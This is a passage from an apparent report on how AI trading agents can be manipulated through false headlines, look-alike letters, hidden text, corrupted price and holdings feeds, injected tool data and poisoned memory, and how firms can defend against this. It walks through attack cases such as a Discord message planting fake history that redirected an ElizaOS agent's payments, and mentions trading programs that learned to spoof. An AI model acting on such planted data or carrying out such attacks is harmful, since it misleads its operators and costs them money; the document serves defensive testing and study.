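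The first signal comes from an LSTM, an older type of neural network for analysing sequences. It forecasts the next day's price from the previous 50 days, and the system calculates the expected change as a share of today's price (Δ). For the second signal, the language model matches each headline to a company and scores it from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The system averages the day's scores for each company and then takes the average over seven days (s̄). It combines the two signals as follows:

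combined signal = wₚ × Δ + wₙ × s̄

The weights wₚ and wₙ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The system buys if the result is above a set threshold, bets on a price fall if it is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash.

Suppose false headlines lower one day's average score from 0.6 to −0.9. The seven-day average then falls by 0.21 and stays lower for a week. If the price forecast falls by one percentage point, Δ changes by only 0.01. With equal weights, the false headlines would have 21 times as much influence as that change in the forecast. The researchers chose their weights by testing on past data, so the actual ratio will differ, but the example shows how one day's headlines can outweigh the price forecast.

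Without an attack, the system returned 19.2% over the 14 months from February 2024 to April 2025. A version that used only the price forecast returned 7.9%. The headlines therefore improved returns, so an attacker who corrupted them could do real damage.

Rizvani and colleagues tested two ways of altering headlines. The first replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet. The model then failed to connect the headline with the company, so the calculation left out genuine news. The second added a negative phrase that the model could read but a web page would not display. Each trial altered the headlines about one stock on one day. The team ran about 8,000 trials across the stocks and days of the test period.

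The first tests used FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text. Look-alike letters prevented it from matching 99% of the altered headlines, and hidden text reversed the sentiment of 66%. On average, look-alike letters lowered returns by 3.7 percentage points and hidden text by 3.2, or about $37,000 and $32,000 on the simulated $1 million account. In the worst case, altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024 lowered the system's return by 17.7 percentage points, to about 1.5%. The paper's abstract calls this a reduction in annual returns, but the figure covers the whole 14 months.

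Some attacks raised the return. Using look-alike letters in Nvidia's headlines on 29 February 2024, one day after the worst case, increased it by 4.6 points. Hidden text lowered the return in 77% of trials. One day's headlines can have a large effect on the return because a different trade changes the shares and cash the system holds, which affects every later trade. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from the system's sensitivity to any disturbance. Repeating the test with small random changes to the system's orders would show how much.

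The results tables list ten models, three for finance and seven general-purpose, although the abstract mentions only six general-purpose ones. The table below gives the average size of the change in return for each model. It counts both gains and losses, so FinBERT's figure for look-alike letters is higher than its average loss.

| Model | Return without attack | Change with look-alike letters (points) | Change with hidden text (points) |
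| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinLLaMA (finance) | 19.5% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| FinBERT (finance) | 19.2% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| FinGPT (finance) | 17.0% | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 16.8% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| o3 Pro | 16.5% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 4o-mini-high | 16.1% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9% | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15.2% | 3.8 | 3.9 |

OpenAI's o3, which also reasons before it answers, was the most resistant. It matched 88% of headlines to the right company despite the look-alike letters, compared with 50% for GPT-5. But it earned 2.4 points less than FinBERT when nobody attacked. On these figures, o3 would be the better choice only if the chance of one look-alike attack during the 14 months exceeded roughly three in four. Cleaning the text before any model reads it would be cheaper for a firm, and it stopped the particular letter substitutions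 in this study.

The comparison between models is weaker evidence than the FinBERT test. For nine of the ten models, the reported share of days affected by look-alike letters equals the fall in matching accuracy to the first decimal place. Separate trading simulations would be unlikely to agree so closely with the accuracy results, so the reported shares may just repeat them.

### A lower success rate on Bitcoin data

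*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower success rate. Its attack changed 16 of an agent's 60 decisions (27%) on Bitcoin data from March and April 2023. This agent traded crypto, so the lower rate doesn't show that it was more than twice as safe as the agent that traded stocks.

Liu and colleagues made small changes to genuine news, such as altering a figure or the stated cause of an event, and kept only versions that stayed close to the original. Wang and Saxena instead invented dramatic events. The Bitcoin agent selected its own news from a larger collection, and on average 69% of the items it selected were false. It also kept a memory of earlier days. The attack continued every day, so a wrong decision in the first week could affect the agent's memory and holdings in the fifth. A changed decision on a given day may therefore not be due to that day's false news.

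Liu and colleagues also assumed a more powerful attacker, who learned which earlier texts had worked and could add misleading guidance to the agent's instructions. Without that guidance, the attack succeeded on 14 of 60 decisions (23%). The attacker with more access therefore succeeded less often, most likely because small edits give an agent less reason to change its decision than a reported arrest does. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has tried both kinds of text on the same agent.

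The effect on returns was again erratic. The attack reduced the agent's return from 23.5% to 22.3%. Under three other attack methods, which changed fewer decisions, the return rose to between 40% and 53%. Sixty days of trading in one asset is too little data to estimate a financial loss.

Attacks of this kind are older than trading agents. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three earlier stock-prediction models by adding a copy of a genuine tweet with one word changed. This reversed between 12% and 20% of predictions that had been correct. In a simulation, an investor who started with $10,000 lost $3,200 more with the attack than without it over about two years. Xie and colleagues needed an optimisation method to choose which word to change, whereas the later attacks on language models mostly use ordinary sentences that anyone could write.

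### Licensed feeds and human review

Institutions usually get their news from paid suppliers, and many have a person approve trades. None of these studies tested either protection. They mostly measure whether false text changes the agent's decision, so their success rates are not estimates of how likely a fund is to make a bad trade. That also depends on whether the text reaches the agent and whether the reviewer lets the trade through.

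If a false item had a 5% chance of reaching a fund's agent, a 62% chance of changing the decision and a 50% chance of passing review, one attempt would succeed about 1.6% of the time. The 5% and 50% figures are invented for the example. A hundred independent attempts would have a 79% chance of at least one success, and an attacker can publish a hundred items cheaply. The real chance would be lower, because a reviewer who caught the first few would probably become more careful.

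Rizvani and colleagues invited 83 people in the industry to answer questions about how they handle news, and 27 replied, 20 of them from asset managers and hedge funds. Sixteen said that data providers prepare the news for their models, and ten mentioned an in-house team. All but three thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a wrong trade. Because the sample is small and the researchers chose whom to invite, the survey shows that the set-up they tested exists but not how common it is.

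A licensed news feed makes false text harder to deliver, and Rizvani and colleagues consider tampering inside a news vendor unlikely. They altered their own copies of genuine headlines from one vendor, Refinitiv, so they did not show that an altered headline would survive the vendor's processing. Firms that collect headlines directly from websites are more exposed. Of four common programs for collecting text from websites, three kept hidden text, and none corrected look-alike letters by default.

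Even a licensed news feed carries companies' press releases, and many research agents also search the open web. Zhang and Stadie point out that commercial search services include paid press-release wires and little-known websites alongside major publishers. False news can still reach an agent through web search even if its operator buys a good news feed.

Human review should work best against the texts that most affected the agents. A trader can often check a reported arrest in a few minutes by calling the company or looking for an official statement. But the trader has to know that the claim needs checking, and this may not be clear from the agent's memo. Zhang and Stadie examined the explanations that single-search systems wrote for their forecasts and found that 95% relied on the invented event and only 6% questioned it.

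Small edits to genuine news are harder to catch because the trader would have to compare the agent's version with the original. Hidden text is even harder to catch because the headline looks normal on a screen. The trader might notice the problem only if the system also showed that the model had scored a positive headline as very negative.

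## Testing price feeds, tool outputs and stored memory

Besides news, an agent relies on prices, volumes, holdings, tool outputs and notes it saved earlier. An attacker who corrupts one of these can change an order without anyone seeing suspicious text, so a firm needs to test them separately from the news.

### How a wrong number becomes an order

Suppose a fund sizes a position so that a typical day's price move gains or loses it $1 million:

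position = daily risk budget / daily volatility

Volatility here means the standard deviation of the share's daily percentage moves. To risk $1 million a day at 2% volatility, the fund holds $1 million / 0.02 = $50 million of the shares. If the feed reports 1%, the fund holds $100 million. The shares still move by 2% a day, so the fund risks $2 million. A risk report that uses the same volatility figure will still show $1 million.

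The feed can cause this error even if every price looks plausible. If it delivered the average of the last four closing prices instead of the latest one, measured volatility would fall by about half, assuming that each day's move is independent of the last. By contrast, a single closing price that is 10% too low would raise measured volatility in a 20-day calculation from 2% to about 3.7%, because it adds two false moves, one down and one back up. The fund would then cut its position to about $27 million, selling $23 million of shares unnecessarily.

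If a feed still shows $50 after a share has fallen to $48, the stale quote keeps a rule to sell below $49 from triggering. A slow agent can also act on stale prices without an attacker. Wang and Saxena timed the TradingAgents design at more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration, so a price that was correct at the start may be out of date when the agent sends the order.

Inflated volume data can make a limit on order size ineffective. A fund might cap its orders at 5% of the day's trading volume to avoid moving the price. If one million shares trade but the feed reports ten million, the cap allows an order for 500,000 shares, half the actual volume.

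A test should therefore alter the raw feed, not the finished indicator, and record the price, the indicator, the target position and the order. The tester can then see which step should have caught the error. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a similar test for agents in general, which intercepts an agent's first tool request, replaces one detail with a wrong but valid one, such as a date 180 days off, and lets the agent continue. For a trading agent, the equivalent is a real price for the right share, but from six months ago. A format check would accept it, so the agent or another check has to notice that the price is wrong.

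### Small price changes and forecasting models

Researchers attacked price-forecasting models with false market data before trading agents existed. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2021), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues trained three neural networks to predict from 25 minutes of market data whether a share would rise or fall over the next five. The networks were right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers then calculated one small pattern of price changes and added it to later data they had not used in the calculation.

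The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or less than four cents on a $141 share. In a test of five shares, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average when the pattern was added. That figure overstates the effect, because they would have predicted a rise in many of those cases anyway. A second measure, which appears to count flipped predictions, was 40% to 44% for the attack and 16% to 18% for random changes of the same size.

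The attacker in this study could be someone intercepting the data connection, a dishonest broker, or a hacker who had broken into a broker's systems. The attacker did not need to know which network the victim used, because a pattern designed for one also fooled the other two. But all three networks used the same data-preparation code, so a firm's private model might be harder to fool.

Such small changes are difficult to filter out. Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors on the exact attack. One failed to find the altered data, and the other raised too many false alarms to be useful. Retraining a forecasting model on altered data made it more resistant but cut its accuracy on ordinary data from almost 70% to just under 60%. The researchers suggest comparing prices from several brokers, although timing differences also produce mismatches in unaltered data.

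*The Ephemeral Threat* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2025) traced how forecast errors affect a trading system's profits. According to *SAMLAF* (Apruzzese and Rizvani, 2026), a summary of the project, the system forecast next-day prices for 38 shares and earned 25% in a two-year simulation. Each attack slightly altered the data for one share on one day. In an example from the summary, the forecasts barely changed, but the attack led to one different trade, which affected every later decision.

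More than 60% of the attacks lowered the final return. Part of this may only reflect the system's sensitivity to any disturbance, as in the later headline tests by Rizvani and colleagues. A random disturbance might lower the return about half the time, or more often if the researchers had tuned the system to perform well over those two years.

### False prices and false holdings in TradeTrap

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of test from forecasting models to whole agents. It divides an agent into four components: gathering market information, forming a strategy, tracking the portfolio, and executing trades. It reports attacks on the first three. The tests covered an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools and steps, and a procedural agent, which always analyzes, decides and executes in that order.

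Each agent started with $5,000 and traded shares in about 100 large American companies over one month of historical prices, with no fees or trading costs. The researchers disturbed one component at a time and kept everything else the same.

| What the researchers changed | Adaptive agent: return without and with attack | Procedural agent: return without and with attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News, replaced with false stories | 11.6% → 5.3% | No matching clean run → 5.8% |
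| The agent's own instructions, with their meaning reversed | 7.8% → 0.9% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| Saved trading records, with false trades added | 7.8% → 1.9% | 1.0% → −0.2% |
| Current holdings, as reported to the agent | 7.8% → 9.8% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

The last row shows the most serious failure. The researchers told the procedural agent at every step that it held shares, whatever it had sold. It kept selling, and because the simulation allowed it to sell borrowed shares, its bet on falling prices grew while the market rose. The account fell from $5,000 to about $1,930. Its positions averaged more than six times its capital, and a real broker would probably have stepped in much earlier.

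The adaptive agent received the opposite false record, which showed that it held none of a particular share, and it kept buying more. Its return rose because the share price rose, but its largest holding grew from 39% to 63% of the portfolio. Yan and colleagues conclude that procedural agents are especially vulnerable to false records of their own positions. The experiment does not establish this, because the two agents received different false records. A fair comparison would test each agent with both records.

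The false-news row has a similar problem. The researchers describe the procedural agent's 5.8% as close to its result without an attack, but its attack-free runs in the other tests earned only about 1%. The reversed-instructions test also differs from planting text in a web page, because the researchers edited the agent's own instructions directly. With its instructions reversed, the adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had almost all its money in one stock.

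The false-price test used a compromised data tool that worked normally until a set date. It then reported that Microsoft had fallen 61% to $200 and Apple 60% to $100. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the tool reported normal prices again, and the agent sold everything. On the third day it wrongly counted nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio and made no trades.

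A simple check for implausible moves would catch a 61% fall in Microsoft but miss the 0.02% changes that caused errors in the forecasting models, so a test needs both large and small errors. The delayed start is the more useful lesson for a firm, because a tool can pass every test on the day the firm connects it and send false data a month later. The mistaken Apple holding is harder to interpret because agents sometimes lose track of their positions without an attack, and the study reports no comparison in which genuine prices moved as sharply.

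The size of each loss is weak evidence because there was only one short period and one reported result per condition. How the false-holdings attack worked is more reliable evidence because readers can follow each step. An agent that sells whenever its data shows that it holds shares will keep selling until the data changes or something else stops it. Checking holdings against the broker's records before each order would have exposed the mismatch.

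### Outside text that looks like tool output

An agent can also misread output from a tool that hasn't been compromised. A news tool might return an article's publisher, time and text as separate fields. The firm's supplier fills in the first two, but a stranger may have written the text. Ordinary software reliably keeps the fields apart, but a language model reads them as one stretch of text and may mistake part of the article for a second record with its own publisher and time.

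Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe agent data injection, in which planted text imitates data that the agent has reason to trust, such as a sender's name, a button's identifier or the result of a tool the agent never called. The text contains no orders, and the agent carries out its owner's task correctly but with false data. The fabricated indicator readings in Wang and Saxena's news texts were cruder, since nothing disguised them as output from the firm's own tools.

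The researchers tested an agent based on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, in simulated office, email, banking and travel tasks. Data injection succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks, while planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935. The instruction attacks came from an existing public benchmark, and developers have spent years training models to resist that kind of attack, so the gap may narrow as they start training against false data too. For now, a firm that tests only planted instructions could score almost perfectly and still be vulnerable to false data.

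A filter built to recognise planted instructions caught none of the 108 data attacks. Strictly tracking where each value came from stopped them all, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Marking the genuine fields with unpredictable labels that an outsider could not copy cut the attacks' success rate to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks.

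The attacks that succeeded despite the labels mostly added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction in a history that the agent then totalled. A trading agent that works out its position by adding up completed trades could make the same mistake. Ordinary software should calculate the position from the broker's records and give the agent only the result.

Choi and colleagues also fooled commercial coding agents that asked for permission before acting. This safeguard did not help much, because the agent cited the forged record in its explanation as if it were real. Similarly, a trading agent might write a memo that names Reuters as the source of a claim that came from the body of someone else's press release.

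None of these tests used a trading agent, so the 49.1% is not an estimate for one. A firm can run its own version by placing a harmless false record inside an article and checking whether the agent reports more items than the tool returned. It should also test what happens when the tool itself returns false data, as in TradeTrap, or when a service that relays the firm's traffic to the model alters a reply. Labels on the genuine fields don't protect against either attack, because whoever controls the reply can also write the labels.

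### Poisoned memory

Many agents save notes, past decisions or whole conversations and retrieve them for later tasks. Memory poisoning puts false content into that store. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for this attack, describes the process as follows:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

The system records everything that happens in a session and uses that record to update its memory. Before the next session, it retrieves the parts of memory that seem relevant to the new task. The attacker alters only something a tool returns in one session. The false content enters that session's record and then the memory, and it can influence later sessions even if the original source has disappeared. A test that ends after one decision will therefore miss most of the harm.

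The most detailed case in finance comes from crypto agents, which are more open to strangers than a fund's systems. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues attacked ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade and move cryptocurrency. ElizaOS keeps conversations from different platforms and users in one shared memory. The researchers posted a Discord message containing a made-up history, in which the agent had agreed to send all payments to the attacker's account, followed by a harmless question. The agent answered only the question but saved the whole message. When a user on X later asked it to pay someone else, it sent the money to the attacker. The payment was on a test network, so nobody lost real money.

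The team also built a benchmark of crypto tasks and tested four models on it. Against the strongest, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ordinary prompt injection almost never worked, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. That model dates from early 2025, so current ones may do better. The researchers placed the false history directly in the agent's input, as if the system had retrieved it. A real attacker would also have to get the agent to save the false history and retrieve it at the right moment, which the 55.1% figure doesn't account for.

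*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier research, most of which assumes an attacker who can write to the memory directly or talk to the agent as its user. A more realistic attacker corrupts something that the agent reads through a tool and then saves during its normal work. The example fund's research agent is exposed to this attack because it files its memos with the internal notes.

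Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents which save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection do not prevent this. Patlan and colleagues suggest that detectors miss false memories because they look for new commands, and a false memory looks like a request the agent has already accepted. The best of the three detectors they tried missed about half of the attacks. Training a smaller model on examples of false memories cut the attacks' success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%, but only on simple tasks and on attacks similar to the training examples.

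In the crypto case, the victim could see a payment to the wrong account. A fund might never see such clear evidence. Suppose a false note leads its agent to believe that one company's profit forecasts are always too low. The agent buys slightly too many shares before each announcement and gives a sensible explanation every time. Wang and Saxena point out that such losses look like ordinary market noise, which delays detection. The false trading records in TradeTrap caused losses of this kind. The procedural agent ended the month down 0.2% instead of up 1.0%, and its largest fall from a peak was 1.7% instead of 1.5%, differences too small to prompt a security investigation.

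Returns alone would take far too long to reveal the problem. If a fund's annual returns vary by 10 percentage points and poisoned memory costs it 2 points a year, the loss would equal two standard errors only after 100 years:

2 × 10 / √100 = 2

Comparing the agent with a clean copy is much faster because both copies face the same market. The firm can restore the memory from an earlier date, give both versions today's inputs and compare their orders. This works only if the firm has kept a dated copy of the memory from before the attack. The two versions will also differ for legitimate reasons, since the newer memory contains real lessons, so someone has to trace each important difference to the note that caused it.

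### Spoofing and the order book

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade, to create a false impression of supply or demand. A spoofer who wants to sell might place large buy orders just below the current price, wait for others to respond to the apparent demand, then sell to them and cancel the buy orders. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal in the United States.

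Spoofing can look like feed tampering to someone reading the order book, but it requires a different defence. Tampering makes the firm's data differ from the exchange's, and a second feed may reveal the difference. The orders used in spoofing are real and the exchange reports them accurately. Comparing feeds or checking digital signatures will not help, because every vendor will show the same figures.

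Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, tested whether added orders could fool models that predict prices ten seconds ahead. They calculated a fixed sequence of orders in advance and inserted it into recorded order books for Ford shares. The added orders made up about 1% of the shares on offer or sought. Of the cases that a model would otherwise have correctly classified as something other than the attacker's target, the orders changed 10% to 40% to that target. The rate was highest for a model that the attacker had not used to design the sequence. The optimisation produced patterns similar to those human spoofers use, although nobody had programmed them in.

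Before any attack, the models chose correctly among three outcomes only 34% to 37% of the time, barely better than guessing. The recorded market also could not react to the new orders as real traders would. Goldblum and colleagues had little success with Nvidia, whose shares were expensive and traded less often than Ford's. Nehemya and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that the method suits only thinly traded shares because a busy order book changes before the attacker has finished. Neither team tested the method in a live market, so neither view is a reliable guide to which shares are safe.

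No published study appears to have tested how a language-model agent responds to spoofing by other traders. Research has mostly examined trading programs that break market rules themselves. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews simulations in which programs told only to make a profit learned to spoof, and *TradeGauntlet* (2026) tests controls meant to stop automated traders from breaking market rules.

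Language models may read order books poorly even without an attacker. *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (2026) trained one from scratch on simulated order-book events. The model learned to produce almost perfectly valid sequences of orders, trades and cancellations, but it failed to keep track of the state of the book and found patterns in future orders where none existed. A general-purpose model might behave differently, but an agent that describes an order book fluently does not necessarily understand it, and the fluency is poor evidence that it does.

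An agent that takes four minutes to decide will probably never see a false order that lasts two seconds. The order could still affect the agent through an indicator that measures buying pressure, or through the faster software that carries out its trades. A firm can test both by replaying recorded order books with and without large orders that appear and then vanish, and comparing the size, price and timing of the orders its system would send. The replay cannot show how other traders would have reacted, so it does not measure the full cost of an attack.

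## Choosing defences against manipulated inputs

No single defence stops every attack described so far, so a firm needs several, applied in sequence. Software first cleans the text and checks the prices, then establishes who published each item and whether an independent source confirms it. The agents then weigh what remains, and a cap limits how far one unverified item can move a position. Each defence either adds delay or causes the agent to receive some genuine news late or not at all.

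### Cleaning characters and hidden markup

Cleaning the input converts look-alike letters into ordinary ones and removes text invisible to human readers. Rizvani and colleagues built a module that replaces Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble. It stopped their look-alike attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline, which hardly matters to an agent that needs several seconds to decide.

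The module covers only the letters on its list, but an attacker can also use symbols, such as a vertical bar in place of a lower-case L. Replacing every bar with an L would damage genuine headlines that use bars as separators, such as one the researchers found in Refinitiv's data. A firm could limit the damage by changing a symbol only when the result is the name of a company it follows.

Hidden text is harder to remove completely. Software can easily delete text that the page's code marks as invisible, but attackers can also hide text by making it too small to see or almost the same colour as the background. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors store the raw code and the page as displayed, along with the source and retrieval time of each headline. These records help a firm find the channel that delivered an attack, though they don't stop the attack itself.

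A firm should test its own pipeline instead of assuming that a supplier has cleaned the text. The researchers examined three trading platforms (Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB) and found that none did much to clean the web pages it took in. Cleaning loses almost no genuine news if the software keeps the original and flags what it changed, but it has no effect on false claims written in ordinary, visible words.

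### Range, staleness and cross-vendor checks on prices

A range check holds back a price that has moved implausibly far, such as the 61% fall in Microsoft's share price that TradeTrap's compromised tool reported. The limit is hard to set because real prices also jump, often on the days when a firm most wants to trade. If the example fund follows 500 companies that each report earnings four times a year, and one report in ten moves the share price by more than 10%, a 10% limit would hold back about 200 genuine prices a year. When a price fails the check, the fund should therefore compare it with a second vendor's price, which takes moments, and stop trading only if the two disagree.

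A staleness check compares each price's timestamp with the current time. It catches a feed that has stopped updating, but it misses an old price with a new timestamp. It can also reject good data for thinly traded shares, whose last trade may be hours old, so it should check current buy and sell quotes as well as past trades.

Comparing vendors catches both kinds of error, provided that the vendors collect their data from the exchange separately. The comparison needs some tolerance, because two feeds rarely arrive at exactly the same moment. If a share typically moves 2% over a trading day of 23,400 seconds, and its movements are spread evenly, its typical move in 2.5 seconds is:

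2% × √(2.5 / 23,400) ≈ 0.02%

Genuine prices can move within a few seconds by about as much as the false changes that misled the forecasting models of Nehemya and colleagues. If the feeds being compared are a few seconds apart, a tolerance tight enough to catch that attack would also constantly flag genuine prices.

The firm can still limit the damage by using the more cautious of two vendors' readings. In the earlier position-sizing example, one feed's false volatility of 1% doubled the position to $100 million. A rule that takes the higher of two vendors' volatility figures would have kept it at $50 million. Comparing feeds does not protect against spoofing.

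### Why a text filter cannot tell a false report from a true one

Filters for prompt injection miss false headlines, and Wang and Saxena argue that no filter can reliably catch them by checking only the text of a single item. If a true report and a false report of a chief executive's arrest have the same wording, such a filter must classify them the same way. More generally, if false reports match true ones in every feature that the filter measures, it will block the same share of each.

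The argument doesn't rule out filters that catch careless fakes. Lu and Zhang (2026) tested such a filter in *The Corroboration Illusion*, using AI systems that forecast events from news. They used 500 questions with known outcomes, mostly from prediction markets, and added false AI-written articles to an archive of 17.4 million real ones. The systems used small open models, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger models.

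The researchers' filter measured how predictable an article's wording was, since AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. At a threshold that blocked 5% of genuine articles, it blocked every false one. When the researchers made the false articles less predictable, it caught only 31% of them. The false articles that got through still pushed 67% of opposing forecasts across the 50% mark. The filter detected AI writing, which is a poor sign that an article is false because many companies presumably now use AI to draft genuine press releases.

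Even a good filter is hard to use when false items are rare. Suppose a feed carries 10,000 items a day, 5 of them false, and a filter catches 80% of false items with a 5% false-positive rate:

False items blocked: 5 × 0.80 = 4

Genuine items blocked: 9,995 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Fewer than 1% of the blocked items are false, and one false item still reaches the agent. Reviewing one day's blocked items at two minutes each would take a person almost 17 hours. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04% for even half of the blocked items to be false.

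Such a filter is more useful later, when applied only to the few items about to cause a trade. If 100 items a day get that far, a 5% false-positive rate means about five unnecessary checks, and the firm can verify flagged items instead of deleting them.

### Provenance

Provenance is verifiable evidence of who published an item and whether anyone altered it on the way. Software outside the model has to check it, because models are unreliable at judging sources. When Lu and Zhang labelled the same false articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the most common outlets in the archive, the forecasts moved by 21 or 22 percentage points each time.

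This seems to conflict with Wang and Saxena's finding that a false report of an arrest stopped working once they removed its official source. They suggest that attribution affects trading agents but not forecasters. The tests also differed. Lu and Zhang changed a label attached to a full article, while Wang and Saxena changed the wording of a short post. The model did not verify the source in either case.

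The simplest provenance rule is to accept articles only from an approved list of publishers. Lu and Zhang tested a list of the 2,000 most common publishers. False articles from unlisted publishers had no measurable effect, and forecasts on ordinary questions were as accurate as before. But when the researchers put approved publishers' names on the same articles, 77% of the eligible forecasts crossed the 50% mark, as many as with no defence.

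The list therefore works only if the firm can verify that a text comes from the publisher it names. The firm can use a direct, authenticated connection to the publisher, or a digital signature, a code that only the publisher can produce and that no longer matches if someone changes the text. For a company filing, the software can look up the filing number on the regulator's website. These checks are quick, but Wang and Saxena point out that companies do not yet have the infrastructure to sign other market-moving claims. The first genuine reports of an event often come from people who will never sign anything, so a rule that accepts only verified reports would make the agent late to some real news.

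Provenance also shows only where an item came from, not whether it is accurate. The false White House report of 2013 and the Emulex release both came through genuine channels, so a release that a wire service carries for a company needs confirmation from the company.

### Corroboration from independent sources

Corroboration is agreement between sources that do not depend on one another. Suppose each of two outlets has a 5% chance of carrying a particular false story. If they check it separately, the chance that both carry it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the second copies the first half the time, the chance is about ten times higher:

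0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 2.6%

To count sources correctly, the software has to trace each report back to its origin and treat all copies as one source, including the CNBC and Reuters versions of the false tariff report. The share price is not independent confirmation either, because it may be moving in response to the same false story. Liu and colleagues examined whether price history could make an agent less vulnerable to misleading text. An agent can use price history to detect false claims about past prices, but not to check whether a reported overnight event happened.

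Lu and Zhang tested a system that made one forecast from each article and one with no article, then took the median. Against one false article, this reduced the average shift in the forecast from 13 percentage points to about 3. It also made ordinary forecasts more accurate. With five false articles, which made up the majority, the shift was still 13 points, compared with about 22 without the defence. Publishing five false articles instead of one takes an attacker very little extra effort.

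Choosing articles more strictly made the problem worse because it removed mostly genuine reporting. The attacker had written the false articles for the question, so they scored an average of 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. False articles made up 3.7 of the 5 the forecaster could keep under the stricter rule, compared with 4.1 of 10 under the looser one.

*TrustTrade* (2026) describes a system that gives more weight to signals on which several language-model agents agree. In backtests on noisy markets, the system moved the agents away from extreme risks. This weighting may help when one agent misreads a genuine report, but if all the agents read the same false story, their agreement is no evidence that it is true. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that agents' errors were fully correlated in simulated markets where they shared one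 stream of misleading commentary. When language models did all the trading, prices strayed from underlying values five to seven times as far as in the baseline.

Waiting for a second source can be expensive. Suppose a bad report appears about a company in which the example fund holds $4 million of shares. As in the earlier example, selling on a false report and buying back 5% higher costs $200,000. If the report is true and the shares are going to fall by 5%, waiting until half of the fall has happened costs $100,000. With q as the chance that the report is false, waiting pays on average only if:

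200,000 × q > 100,000 × (1 − q), or q > 1/3

Most news is far more reliable than that, so a rule that always waits would probably lose money. If confirmation is fast enough that only a tenth of the fall happens before the check finishes, waiting costs $20,000 and is worthwhile once q exceeds about 9%. A firm should therefore focus on speeding up checks of the few claims that would justify a large trade, such as reports of an arrest, a takeover or a regulator's decision.

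### How the arrangement of agents changes the result

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents, and some arrangements filter false news much better than others. Wang and Saxena compared three such arrangements with a single agent, using eight stocks, five kinds of false information and five runs of each combination. All of them ended with a trader agent that followed the same rules.

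| Arrangement | How it works | Decisions changed | Measured against its own normal decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | One call to the model | 75% | 75% |
| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader | 28% | 31% |
| Aggregator | Three analysts report to an agent that combines their views for the trader | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader reads the record | 74% | 84% |

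The last column matters because an arrangement that rarely trades could look safe without filtering anything. Correcting for this barely changed the aggregator's result and made debate look worse. The false story appeared in some agent's output in every attacked run, so the defence took effect at the end, when the trader received a cautious summary and declined to act. In the debate, the analysts persuaded one another, and the trader treated their agreement as evidence.

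The 9% is promising but comes from a single day's data, and only one of the eight stocks would have led to a trade without an attack. The test also did not measure how the aggregator responds to true breaking news. All three analysts read the same feed, so an aggregator that reduces the effect of a false arrest report will probably do the same to a true one, and the firm would then miss real news that it pays for.

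*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison of four arrangements over 61 trading days in early 2026, using four technology and car-maker shares and Bitcoin. Each arrangement had three analysts, one each for market data, social media and news. The table shows the results when the researchers replaced 10% of the news analyst's articles with false ones. Success means the system made the exact trade the attacker wanted, on days when it would otherwise have done something else.

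| Model and attacker's aim | Majority vote | Analysts revise, then average | Chain | Central decision agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, sell | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, buy | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |

No arrangement was best in every case. Voting nearly always stopped the attacker from making GPT-4.1 sell, but it failed on 44% of the days when the attacker wanted it to buy. On about the same share of days, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so one deceived analyst was enough to create a majority of two out of three. Deceiving two analysts raised the failure rate to 69%. Voting protects a firm only while the deceived analysts and those who happen to agree with them are a minority.

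These results partly conflict with Wang and Saxena's. The central decision agent most closely matches their aggregator, and its success rates in the table range from 6% to 67%. When the results include hidden instructions and an attack that changed an analyst's own instructions, it was the most vulnerable arrangement on average for both models. One possible reason is that Wang and Saxena passed the aggregator's summary to a separate trader with fixed rules, while the central agent combined the reports and made the decision itself. The models and dates also differed, so it is not yet clear which difference mattered.

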